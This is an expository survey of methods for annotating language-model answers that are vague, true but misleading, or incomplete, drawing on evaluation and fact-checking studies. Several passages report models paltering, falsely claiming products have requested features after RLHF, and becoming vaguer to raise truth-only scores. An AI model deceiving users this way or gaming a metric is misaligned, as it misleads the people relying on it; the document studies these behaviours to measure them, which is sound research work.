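A test can list correct answers at several levels of precision instead of putting every imprecise answer in one category. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) does this for about 12,000 questions. For example, the accepted answers to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" are, from most to least precise, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England.

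They reported accuracy, the share of answers that matched any level, and informativeness, which was e^(−λ(i−1)) for an answer that matched level i and 0 for a wrong answer. The constant λ sets how fast informativeness falls as i increases. If λ is 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea scores 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37.

Accepting answers at every level of precision raised accuracy by only about 5 percentage points when models answered in the usual way, because they tended to give specific answers even when these were wrong. ChatGPT, for example, gave three different birthdays in 1958 for the economist Mark Bils. Yona and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what the answers had in common, which for Bils would be "1958". With this method, accepting every level raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

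Some of that gain may come from guessing. Yona and colleagues acknowledged that a model could guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name, while guessing the right city is much harder.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, extended the idea to long answers. They split an answer into atomic claims and had the model replace the ones it was unsure of with vaguer versions. They measured the share of claims that were wrong separately from how much information remained. For example, they estimated the information in "Alan Turing was born in London" by how far being born in London narrows down the set of all people. Making doubtful claims vaguer improved the trade-off between errors and retained information by up to 35.61% compared with deleting them.

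### The incentive to be vague

If annotators label only whether a claim is true, a model can improve its score by saying less. Ellinger and Groh measured how large this effect can be by asking models when well-known people were born and died, then reducing the answers to a coarser level, such as the century. They also trained each model to give the most detailed answer on which at least 16 of its 20 sampled responses agreed.

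They scored the answers for both accuracy and usefulness. A wrong answer scored −1 and no answer 0. A correct date scored

log(1000 / w) / log(1000 / d)

where w is the length in years of the period named and d is one day, or 1/365 of a year. An answer that narrows the date only to a thousand years scores 0, and an exact day scores 1. These are the results for dates from two small models, with usefulness multiplied by 100:

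| Model | Answers | Accuracy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Unchanged | 13.8% | −73.5 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Cut to the century | 87.1% | 3.4 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | After training | 56.0% | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Unchanged | 38.4% | −23.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Cut to the year | 74.5% | 15.0 |
| Ministral 3 3B | After training | 69.5% | 29.6 |

Replacing the dates in LFM's answers with centuries made its accuracy six times as high without adding any knowledge. The answers became less harmful, but were barely better than no answer. For Ministral, the century-only answers would score higher if answers were labelled only for truth, although the trained model's answers were about twice as useful.

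The formula also shows how often a model must be right for answering to beat silence:

| Level of answer | Score if correct | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

SimpleQA encourages guessing because it accepts only the most detailed answer, whereas accepting any true answer encourages vagueness. On SimpleQA, a model that is sure of the decade and 60% sure of the year gets no credit for answering with the decade. Wei and colleagues showed that under their main metric, a model scores better by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure, so this one should name the year.

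The obvious remedy is to score informativeness separately, as Yona and colleagues did. An annotator could mark the second Curie answer as supported and use a second label to mark it as less precise than the question required. This keeps the first label binary and avoids a middle label that would group vague but true claims with half-false ones.

A separate score still requires deciding how to weigh detail against error. Ellinger and Groh also compared models' answers with generic ones such as "an author", using a rule that ranked any correct answer above silence and silence above an error. More detail counted only when both answers were correct. The generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, trained or not. Their usefulness score has the opposite weakness, because it penalizes a near miss as much as a large error. For the year of Curie's first prize, both 1904 and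 1804 would score −1.

Detail can also be hard to judge. A program can calculate the length of a time period, but most answers can't be measured this way. Two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers for detail, ignoring correctness, and agreed on 68% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.55.

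## Claims that are true but misleading

The third Curie answer is literally true. The reader asked whether the French academies accepted Curie, and the model answered that the Academy of Medicine elected her in 1922. But the reader will probably conclude that the academies welcomed her, when the Academy of Sciences had rejected her in 1911.

### How a true claim implies a false one

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners work out what a speaker means from what the speaker says. He argued that conversations are usually cooperative, so listeners expect each contribution to suit the purpose of the exchange. One of the rules they expect speakers to follow is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*). Listeners use such rules to infer unstated meanings, which Grice called implicatures.

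A reader of the third Curie answer might reason as follows:

1. I asked about the French academies in general.
2. A rejection would matter to my question, so a cooperative speaker who knew of one would mention it.
3. The answer mentions only an election.
4. Therefore no academy rejected her.

The false conclusion comes from the sentence and the question together. If the reader had asked when the Academy of Medicine elected Curie, the same sentence would be a complete answer and would imply nothing about the Academy of Sciences.

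### Lies, palters and honest statements

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, divide a lie into three parts: the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener ends up with a false belief. A palterer intends to deceive and leaves the listener with a false belief, but says nothing literally false. For example, a bridge player might boast of reaching the finals of a world pairs championship without mentioning that 10% of the pairs did. Rogers and Zeckhauser distinguish paltering from failing to disclose something, because a palterer actively makes true statements to create the wrong impression.

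*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives another example. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before.

Honest speakers can also cause false beliefs. In an example from the same entry, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him, because they think deception must be intentional.

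| | Literally false? | Intended to deceive? | Causes a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Palter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Honest statement, misread | No | No | Yes |

The table follows Schauer and Zeckhauser, but philosophers disagree about the details. Under the most widely accepted definition, a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it, or if it is true but the speaker thinks it is false. A minority also count a deliberate false implicature as a lie.

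An annotator who has only a model's answer can't tell whether the model intended anything, so a workable label for misleading claims has to cover both true statements meant to mislead and honest ones that readers misunderstand. The label also needs a limit, because someone can misread almost any sentence. The usual limit is what a reasonable reader would believe, which depends on the audience. Paul's mistake, for example, would be natural in a church but surprising in a philosophy department.

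### Why "misleading" is not halfway between true and false

The argument against putting misleading claims in the middle of a truth scale has four premises:

1. Whether a claim is true depends only on what it states and on the facts.
2. Whether a claim misleads also depends on the belief it produces, and so on the question and on what the reader already knows.
3. The same claim can therefore mislead one reader and inform another while being equally true for both.
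4. The middle of a truth scale is for claims that are less than fully true.

A claim therefore does not belong in the middle of the scale just because it is misleading. The sentence about the Academy of Medicine illustrates the third premise, because changing the question makes it misleading but no less true.

False claims can also fail to mislead. Schauer and Zeckhauser give the example of inflated letters of recommendation, which readers know to discount. Truth and misleadingness therefore vary separately:

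| | Reader ends up with a true belief | Reader ends up with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | "In 1922", when asked when the Academy of Medicine elected Curie | The third Curie answer |
| False claim | Inflated praise that the reader discounts | "Curie won the medicine prize in 1911" |

A defender of a single scale can reject the fourth premise. A scale could measure how accurate the reader's resulting beliefs are instead of how true the words are. The third Curie answer would then fall near the middle, because the reader learns of a real election but wrongly infers that there was no rejection.

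### The case for one scale

Fact-checkers often use a single scale of this kind, as PolitiFact does when it rates a claim Half True for missing context. Fact-checkers at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) use more specific verdicts, such as "cherry picking", and also sort them into three levels: negative, in-between and positive. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) found up to 30 different verdicts in a sample of 60 ABC fact-checks.

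A single scale for both false and misleading claims has practical advantages. Most readers want to know how far they can rely on a claim, whatever is wrong with it. A scale that counted only literal errors would give better ratings to politicians who mislead with carefully chosen words. Many claims also combine a small error with missing context, and a single scale lets a fact-checker rate the overall impression without separating the two.

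A single rating doesn't show how to fix a claim. A claim rated Half True may contain a wrong number, or it may be accurate and need only a sentence of context.

A misleading claim can leave the reader entirely wrong rather than half right. Every word of Mary's reply is true, but it gives John a completely wrong answer to his question. On a scale of how accurate John's belief is, her reply belongs at the bottom with an outright lie. Misleading claims would therefore be spread over most of such a scale, and a rule that assigns them all an intermediate level would mislabel many of them.

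### Seven scales instead of one

Soprano and colleagues tried using several scales instead of one. They asked 200 crowd workers to rate 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Ten workers rated each statement for overall truthfulness and seven other qualities: correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness, informativeness and the speaker's trustworthiness. Each rating ran from −2 (completely disagree) to +2 (completely agree).

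None of the seven scales directly measures whether a statement misleads. The closest is completeness, which the instructions contrasted with "telling only a part of the story". The third Curie answer could score +2 for correctness and −1 for completeness, which would record its truth separately from its main fault.

The workers did distinguish between the scales, and only 12% gave the same rating on all of them. Across the PolitiFact statements, average ratings for overall truthfulness correlated at 0.86 with correctness, 0.68 with completeness and 0.55 with precision. Soprano and colleagues concluded that the seven qualities were independent. That conclusion is too strong for correctness and completeness, which correlated at 0.69 with each other.

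Agreement between workers was barely better than chance, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.02 and 0.08 on every scale. Workers took 85 seconds on average to rate overall truthfulness, which included finding a source, and less than 10 seconds for each of the seven other qualities. There were no expert ratings for those seven, so nobody could check the workers' averages for accuracy. The extra scales can suggest why a statement got a low rating, but combining them did not bring the workers closer to the experts' verdicts on truthfulness.

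### A yes-or-no label for paltering

A simpler option is to keep the label for truth and add a second for whether the text misleads. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used yes-or-no labels for four kinds of bullshit that a model may produce. They took the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
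|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Persuasive language with no substance | A red car "combines style, charm, and adventure" |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving out key facts | A fund has shown "strong returns", with no mention of its high risks |
| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids a firm statement | A product "may" help in "some" cases |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | A drone system greatly reduces delivery times |

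The language model o3-mini did most of the labelling. Its instructions defined paltering as misleading people with technically true statements that "intentionally omit key context or details". This definition combines truth, intent and effect, but a judge can only guess at the intent.

One example of paltering comes from a simulated shop, where the assistant has data on each product's features but the customer sees only the prices. A customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The cheaper of the two models with this filter costs $302. The assistant instead recommends a $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". It praises this model for being bagless and for having a cord, which means there is no battery to run out. It doesn't mention that the product data doesn't specify the model's filter type. An annotator who split this reply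 into atomic claims would find support for many of them, including the price, the cord and the lack of a bag.

To test the labels, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people. Ten people judged each of 30 replies for each category, and the researchers compared the automatic judge with the majority:

| Category | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge and majority (kappa) | Judge and majority (percent) |
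|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 0.41 | 70.0% |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 0.39 | 70.0% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 0.21 | 83.3% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 0.80 | 90.0% |

When at least 80% of the people agreed, the judge matched the majority every time. That result may rest on only a few replies, because each category had just 30 and Liang and colleagues did not report how many reached the 80% threshold. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning before giving their opinion, and 92% of their responses on paltering agreed with the judge. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that seeing the reasoning had probably influenced the participants.

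### Training on human feedback

Liang and colleagues also used the labels to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In the simulated shop, this training raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased paltering by 57.8%, more than it increased any of the other three categories. Paltering rose much less in two other tests, by 7.9% across 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant and by 4.1% on political questions.

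Paltering also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each category reduced the value of what customers chose after the conversation, holding the other three constant. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed just over 0.5. The paltering label predicted worse purchases, which is some evidence that it captures something real despite the low agreement.

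Ordinary false claims also increased. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the share of Llama-3-8b's replies claiming that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. A binary truth label would catch these claims but miss the increase in paltering.

The study's own Bullshit Index would also miss claims that are true but misleading. The index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between what a model states and the probability it assigns to the statement being true, so 1 means that the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. But a model that misled people only with true statements could score close to 0, because its statements would match its probabilities.

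### Measuring what the reader believes

If a claim misleads by producing a false belief, researchers can try to measure the belief directly. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models talk to each other in four settings, such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. Each conversation had a known set of facts, such as whether the house had a garage. Another model estimated what the listener believed about each fact before and after the conversation.

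Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(D_after − D_before) / n

where D is the total distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts, and n is the number of times the speaker spoke. With yes-or-no beliefs, D is simply the number of facts that the listener has wrong. A positive score means that the conversation moved the listener away from the truth. In one example, a buyer starts with two wrong beliefs about a house and ends with none after three updates, so the score is −2/3.

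Abdulhai and colleagues compared this measure with four others. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated how closely each measure followed their ratings:

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Whether beliefs moved away from the facts | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How much beliefs changed in any direction | 0.738 |
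| Deception count | Share of statements judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of statements judged false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | Average deceptiveness from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Both measures based on beliefs did better than the three based on single statements. Belief misalignment's lead over deceptive regret may be due to chance, because with 60 conversations the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.788 is roughly 0.67 to 0.87. Still, deceptive regret is flawed because an honest speaker who corrects many false beliefs gets a high score.

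The measure depends on accurate estimates of what the listener believes. In one conversation from Abdulhai and colleagues, a charity worker talks at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya and never mentions that the charity has yet to help 100 children. None of the worker's statements counted as deceptive, but belief misalignment was 0.25. The score rose because the donor came to believe that the charity was new and had high costs, and stopped believing that it planned the kitchen. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the score to the omission, but the omission probably did not raise it, because in their own figures the donor already believed at the start that the charity had helped 100 children. The estimate that the donor stopped believing in the kitchen was probably wrong, since the worker had talked about it at length.

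This example also shows a gap in the measure, which doesn't penalize a speaker for leaving an existing false belief uncorrected, since the belief hasn't changed.

Adding up a reader's errors across several beliefs can also hide a misleading claim. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that each of the two academies accepted Curie. After the third Curie answer, the reader is certain that the Academy of Medicine accepted her and 90% sure that the Academy of Sciences did too. The total distance from the truth falls from 1 to 0.9, so the answer counts as slightly helpful, even though it misled the reader about the Academy of Sciences. Reporting each belief separately would reveal the error.

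The experiment also left out many of the inferences that make true claims misleading. Abdulhai and colleagues treated the facts in each conversation as unrelated. In their example, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and a buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. They excluded such cases because human annotators would have found them hard to judge reliably.

### Whether annotators can agree on what a reader would infer

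The low agreement in these studies supports the objection that a label for misleading claims will mostly record annotators' personal opinions if they can't agree on what a reasonable reader would infer. An alpha of 0.11 for paltering is far too low to trust one person's label.

But the annotators in that study had little chance of doing well, because they saw the customer's question and the assistant's reply but not the facts the assistant had withheld. Someone who reads that a fund has shown strong returns can't tell from the reply alone that the assistant left out the fund's high risks. The annotators had to guess whether something was missing and whether the omission was intentional. Their disagreement may reflect different guesses about the facts as much as different views of what a reader would infer.

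Agreement was also low on judgments other than whether a claim was misleading. In the experiment with seven scales, workers' agreement on correctness was close to chance, but few people would conclude that correctness is a matter of opinion. The workers' average ratings of overall truthfulness still rose with the experts' verdicts. Similarly, the human ratings of deceptive conversations can't have been mostly noise, because noise would not produce a correlation as high as 0.788.

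Annotators might agree more if they answered two simpler questions instead of one hard one. One group would read only a question and the model's answer, then say what they now believed, for example whether the Academy of Sciences had ever rejected Curie. Another group would check those beliefs against the evidence. An accurate answer would count as misleading if most readers came away with the same false belief. Abdulhai and colleagues did something similar with a language model in place of the readers. Disagreement among human readers would be informative, because it would distinguish an answer that misleads 30% of them from one that misleads 90%.

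This procedure takes more work than assigning a single label, and someone still has to choose which beliefs to ask about. A question about rejection may itself make readers suspicious. Asking them to write their conclusions in their own words would reduce that risk but make the replies harder to compare.

Annotators can still disagree about misleading claims when they rate them on a single truth scale. An annotator choosing between True and Half True for the third Curie answer has to decide what a reader would infer from it. If two annotators choose different levels, their labels don't show whether they disagreed about the facts or about what a reader would infer.

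## Answers that mislead by leaving things out

The third Curie answer is a single sentence, so an annotator who finds it misleading can label that sentence. The fourth answer describes the 1903 physics prize and names only Marie Curie. It is harder to label because every claim in it can be true, but the reader will probably think that she won alone.

Annotators who work claim by claim label only what is in the answer, so they can't record that it leaves out Henri Becquerel's half of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. A scale with more levels doesn't help, because each true claim would still get the top rating for accuracy. To record the omission, an annotator has to judge the whole answer, and someone must first decide what it should have contained.

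### Incomplete answers and false beliefs

Some omissions leave readers with a false belief, while others only leave them knowing less than they wanted to. Here are three possible accounts of the 1903 prize:

| Answer | What is missing | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Names only Marie Curie | The other two winners | Believes that she won alone |
| Says that she shared the prize with two others | Their names | Knows less, but believes nothing false |
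| Names all three winners | The size of each share | May wrongly assume equal shares |

The first two answers omit the same names, but only the first is misleading, because readers of the second learn there were other winners. The third may or may not be misleading, depending on what the reader assumes.

An annotator can tell whether an omission makes an answer misleading or only incomplete by imagining that the model adds the missing fact. The original answer was misleading if the reader would then have to give up a belief, and incomplete if the reader would only learn something new.

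### Checking a list of required facts

One way to label omissions is to list the facts an answer should contain and count how many it includes. If the list for the 1903 prize has the three winners, the fourth Curie answer covers one fact out of three, or one out of six if the list also has each winner's share. Adding the shares would lower an answer that names only the three winners from full marks to half. The score therefore depends on who writes the list, and an answer loses nothing for omitting a fact that the list's author forgot.

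*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether automatic judges detect missing facts. The judges compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and paired each question with two answers, which gave 400 rows per dataset. One answer was always an exact copy of the reference, labelled supported. The other depended on the dataset:

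- For TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it was a wrong answer, labelled unsupported.
- For ASQA, whose questions can be read in several ways, it covered the first half of the dataset's short answers and was labelled partially supported.
- For QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers, it listed the first half of them and was also labelled partially supported.

An atomic judge split the model's answer into claims and checked each against the reference. A holistic judge assessed the answer as a whole for correctness and completeness. A third judge split the reference into facts and checked whether the answer covered each one.

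These are the shares of partially supported ASQA answers that each method labelled correctly:

| Judge model | Splits the answer | Judges it whole | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

Splitting the answer worked worst because it doesn't produce a list of what is missing. The comparison was slightly unfair, since only the holistic judge's main instructions mentioned completeness. But in a smaller test with Opus 4.6, the atomic judge still did worse than the holistic judge when asked to consider completeness.

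On TruthfulQA, judging an answer in parts was at least as accurate as judging it whole for all four models tested, and clearly more accurate for two. The wrong answers in that dataset contradict the reference, so a judge can find the error by checking what the answer contains.

### Coverage and factual error

Zhang warns that the partially supported label in this experiment measures how much of the reference an answer covers, and doesn't necessarily indicate a factual error. One ASQA question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The shortened answer gives the official date, 28 July 1923. The reference also includes the later start of work on the arch, in October 1928, so the answer counts as partially supported. But it answers the question, and few readers would feel misled. The fourth Curie answer would get the same label for a much worse omission.

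Zhang also labelled 60 of the rows by hand, using a looser standard closer to factual correctness. The new labels differed from the originals on nine rows, all ASQA answers that went from partially supported to supported. One of these answers gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, as the question asked, but left out the date it passed.

Those nine changes reversed the ranking of the methods. The table shows how many of the 60 rows each method got right, as a range across the three judge models:

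| Method | Original labels | Looser labels |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the answer | 48–53 | 54–55 |
| Judges it whole | 50–55 | 52–53 |
| Splits the reference | 55–59 | 50–52 |

The differences are small, and only one person assigned the looser labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. The reversal still makes sense, because a judge that flags every missing fact will do well if the reference labels count all omissions as errors and badly if they count only harmful ones.

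Splitting the reference can also be too strict for ordinary answers. Zhang had two models write 100 full answers to ASQA questions, and judges using this method marked only 19% to 36% of them as supported. Nobody had checked that the answers were complete, so some probably lacked something important. But when most full answers fail, the label doesn't help a reader tell a harmless omission from a serious one.

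### Verdicts for missing context

Fact-checkers can instead use a separate verdict for claims that mislead by leaving something out. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collects 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined, and adds a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", to the usual "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". Its guidelines give the example "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only run unopposed. The claim is true, but it suggests that she has beaten opponents.

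The same verdict also covers claims on which sources disagree. That is a different problem, because none of the evidence about Alice conflicts with the claim. A reader who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the claim needs more context or sources disagree about it.

To measure agreement, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second set of annotators find their own evidence on 100 claims and choose a verdict for each. Fleiss's kappa was 0.503. Another version of kappa, which treats all four verdicts as equally likely by chance, was 0.619, which corresponds to agreement on about 71 of the 100 claims. Some of the disagreement may have come from finding different evidence.

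Neither figure shows whether annotators can recognise cherry-picking. Xu (2026) points out in *Cherry-pick Override* that the dataset's creators did not report agreement for each verdict separately. Only 6% to 8% of claims have the combined verdict, so a sample of 100 would typically contain about seven. The annotators could have disagreed on all seven and still reached the same overall kappa.

Automatic systems have done badly on this verdict. The original AVeriTeC system chose it whenever some evidence supported the claim and some refuted it. Even with the annotators' evidence, its F1 score was 0.15 on this verdict and 0.74 on refuted claims. F1 combines the share of such claims a system finds with the share of its findings that are right, and 1 is a perfect score. The rule doesn't work for claims like the one about Alice, because the fact that she ran unopposed doesn't refute the statement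 that she never lost. The system also mistook harmless context for contradiction. In a later competition on the dataset, no system scored above 0.1 on this verdict, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026).

Xu gave newer language models the evidence for 150 claims labelled with the combined verdict. Four models working alone chose supported or refuted for between 21.3% and 48.0% of the claims, although the instructions described the combined verdict in detail and gave three examples. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence conflicted, two of the models said it did for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong.

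Xu takes the verdict to mean that the evidence both supports and refutes the claim. If some of the 150 claims were like the one about Alice, a model that labeled them "supported" judged their wording correctly and missed only the misleading impression they give. Part of the measured error may therefore come from using one label for both conflicting evidence and accurate but misleading claims.

HKBU Fact Check, a service at Hong Kong Baptist University, has separate verdicts for misleading and partially true statements. Its *Verdicts and Explanations* defines Misleading to include statements "presented in part" that make the audience believe something untrue. The label also covers statements shared with false context, so it doesn't always indicate an omission.

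### Looking for hidden evidence

Another approach starts with the evidence and looks for facts that would undermine what a claim implies. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a dataset of 14,994 claims from PolitiFact to test it. In one of their examples, a politician says that unemployment is at its lowest in half a century, which shows that the government's policies are working. The unemployment figure is correct. The claim doesn't mention three other facts:

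- Most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work.
- Many discouraged workers had stopped looking for jobs and were no longer counted.
- Job growth was especially strong in hospitality and retail.

All three are hidden evidence, meaning they are relevant but missing from the claim. Only the first two are critical, because they weaken the suggestion that the economy is doing well.

Their system, TRACER, looks for critical hidden evidence in four steps:

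1. It separates the evidence that the claim already presents from the evidence that it leaves out.
2. It infers the message that the speaker wants to convey.
3. It lists the assumptions behind that message and asks whether the message would still hold if each were false.
4. It finds hidden evidence that bears on the important assumptions, then reconsiders the original verdict.

The fourth Curie answer implies that she won alone, which assumes that nobody else received a share. The implied message is false if that assumption is false, so the other winners' shares are critical hidden evidence.

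Tang and colleagues added TRACER to HiSS, a method that splits a claim into parts and checks each one. HiSS found 37.9% of the half-true claims in the test set on its own and 66.8% with TRACER. Its F1 score for these claims rose from 44.4 to 60.5 out of 100. HiSS alone had labelled the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher" true because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's policies, found that electricity prices had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

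This approach still depends on someone deciding what to look for. The evidence came from PolitiFact's articles, so journalists had already found the missing facts. A system checking a new answer from a language model would have to find any missing facts itself.

Tang and colleagues' half-true label also combines PolitiFact's Mostly True and Half True ratings, although a Half True claim can contain an error as well as an omission. They counted Mostly False claims as false, but these ignore critical facts too, so some of the worst omissions may be outside the half-true group.

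*Beware of deception* (2023), an earlier study of half-truths, also used PolitiFact claims. One of its half-true examples is an advertisement saying that Florida's governor, Rick Scott, cut education to pay for corporate tax breaks. The fact-checkers doubted that the two were causally linked. The advertisement states that link outright, so the example doesn't test whether a system can detect an omission.

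### Comparing a news preview with the full story

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, studied news previews on social media, which consist of a headline and an image. Many people share articles without opening them, so a misleading preview can spread even if the full article is accurate.

Li and colleagues had a language model describe what a reader would understand from an article's preview alone, then from the full article. The model labelled the preview misleading if the article would substantially change or overturn the reader's main conclusions, and not misleading if it would mostly add detail. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the previews independently and agreed on more than 84% of them. The researchers kept only the previews on which the two models agreed, and built a balanced set of 6,000.

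Three people then checked the 1,000 previews in the test set. The labels matched human judgments 94% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81. That is much higher than the agreement on paltering in the study by Liang and colleagues, but the task was easier because the checkers had access to the full story and the researchers had removed many of the borderline cases. The checkers also saw the model's interpretations and verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them.

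Li and colleagues used the test set to compare standard models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering:

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Other previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, reasoning | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 19% |

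Most standard models were biased towards labelling previews "not misleading", and one of them, LLaVA-7B, gave every preview that label. The smaller reasoning models caught more misleading previews but also raised many false alarms, often because they treated minor differences between the preview and the article as misleading. For the largest Qwen model, reasoning added false alarms without catching any more misleading previews.

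False alarms would be a bigger problem outside this test, in which half the previews were misleading. If only 100 of 1,000 previews were misleading, then at the rates in the table the GLM model would flag 79 of them and 360 harmless ones, so fewer than one in five of its warnings would be right. The standard version of the largest Qwen model would flag 76 misleading previews and 36 harmless ones.

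Missing background or conditions caused about two thirds of the misleading previews. Restoring a few words of context can often correct these cases if the annotator records which fact is missing. When Li and colleagues told a model that headlines were misleading but not why, it corrected only 17% of them.

### Whether every answer omits something

No answer can include everything. A full account of the 1903 prize might describe the ceremony, the committee's discussions and each winner's earlier experiments. If annotators can object to any gap they notice, the label will mostly reflect how much detail each of them likes.

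The usual test is that an omission counts as misleading only if the missing fact is relevant to the reader's question. This works well for narrow questions. If someone asks whether Marie Curie won a physics prize in 1903, "yes" is a complete answer, even though it omits Becquerel's share. Annotators who check language models can apply this test more easily than people who check politicians, because they can usually see the question.

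When a request is broad, relevance rules out fewer omissions. Almost any fact about the 1903 prize is relevant to an account of it, just as hospitality jobs are relevant to a claim about unemployment. To decide whether an omission is misleading, annotators also need to ask whether the missing fact would overturn something the reader now believes, as Becquerel's share of the prize would, unlike details of the ceremony.

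Results from Tang and colleagues suggest that this second test is useful. When TRACER treated every assumption behind a claim's message as important, its F1 score for half-true claims was about the same (61.2 instead of 60.5), but its average F1 across true, half-true and false claims fell from 65.7 to 61.7 because it raised more false alarms.

Readers can still draw different conclusions from the same words. One preview in the study by Li and colleagues said that Turkish soldiers were standing guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square. The full article was about a failed military coup. Some annotators called the preview misleading because they thought it suggested routine security. Another annotator did not call it misleading because they had already taken it as a sign of major military action.

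The second test also can't be used to judge answers that are merely incomplete, because their omissions don't create a false belief. For those cases, annotators need an agreed list of required facts before they see the answers. The list's author must choose the facts and may also need to weight them by how much their absence would matter to the reader.

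## Claims whose label depends on the reading or on outside knowledge

An annotator may be unable to choose between supported and unsupported even when the claim isn't partly true. Suppose an answer about Marie and Pierre Curie states that "Curie won another Nobel Prize in 1911". The claim is true if "Curie" means Marie and false if it means Pierre.

A label can also depend on whether the annotator uses outside knowledge. Suppose a source gives only the year of Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize, 1903, and a model's summary adds that this was two years after the prizes began. An annotator can confirm the addition only by knowing that the first prizes date from 1901, which isn't in the source.

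### Doubt and partial truth

More information can remove doubt about a claim, but it can't make a partly true claim fully true. If the annotator learns which Curie the model meant, they can label the claim about 1911 as supported or unsupported. The answer that gives Curie's prizes as physics and medicine is half right no matter what the annotator learns.

A score can change considerably depending on whether the middle label means that a claim is half right or that the annotator was in doubt. Suppose annotators mark 70 claims supported, 20 in the middle and 10 unsupported, and the middle label has half weight. The score is 80%, which is fair if the 20 claims are all half right. If the annotators were in doubt about all 20, the score could be anything from 70% to 90% once they had the missing information.

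### FaithBench's grey labels

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, gave doubt a label of its own. Their dataset has 660 summaries, written by ten models from 66 passages. They favoured passages whose summaries had divided automatic detectors, which are programs that flag unsupported text. Annotators marked each stretch of a summary that might be a hallucination, meaning here a statement that the passage doesn't support, and chose a label:

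| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Questionable | Not clearly a hallucination; the verdict may depend on whom you ask |
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so a reader finds it acceptable or welcome |
| Unwanted | Clearly a hallucination, and not benign |

Bao and colleagues then ranked the labels by severity, from consistent (no hallucination) through benign and questionable to unwanted. They gave each summary the worst label it contained. Doubt therefore counts as worse than a harmless addition, even when an annotator is unsure only whether a statement is consistent or benign.

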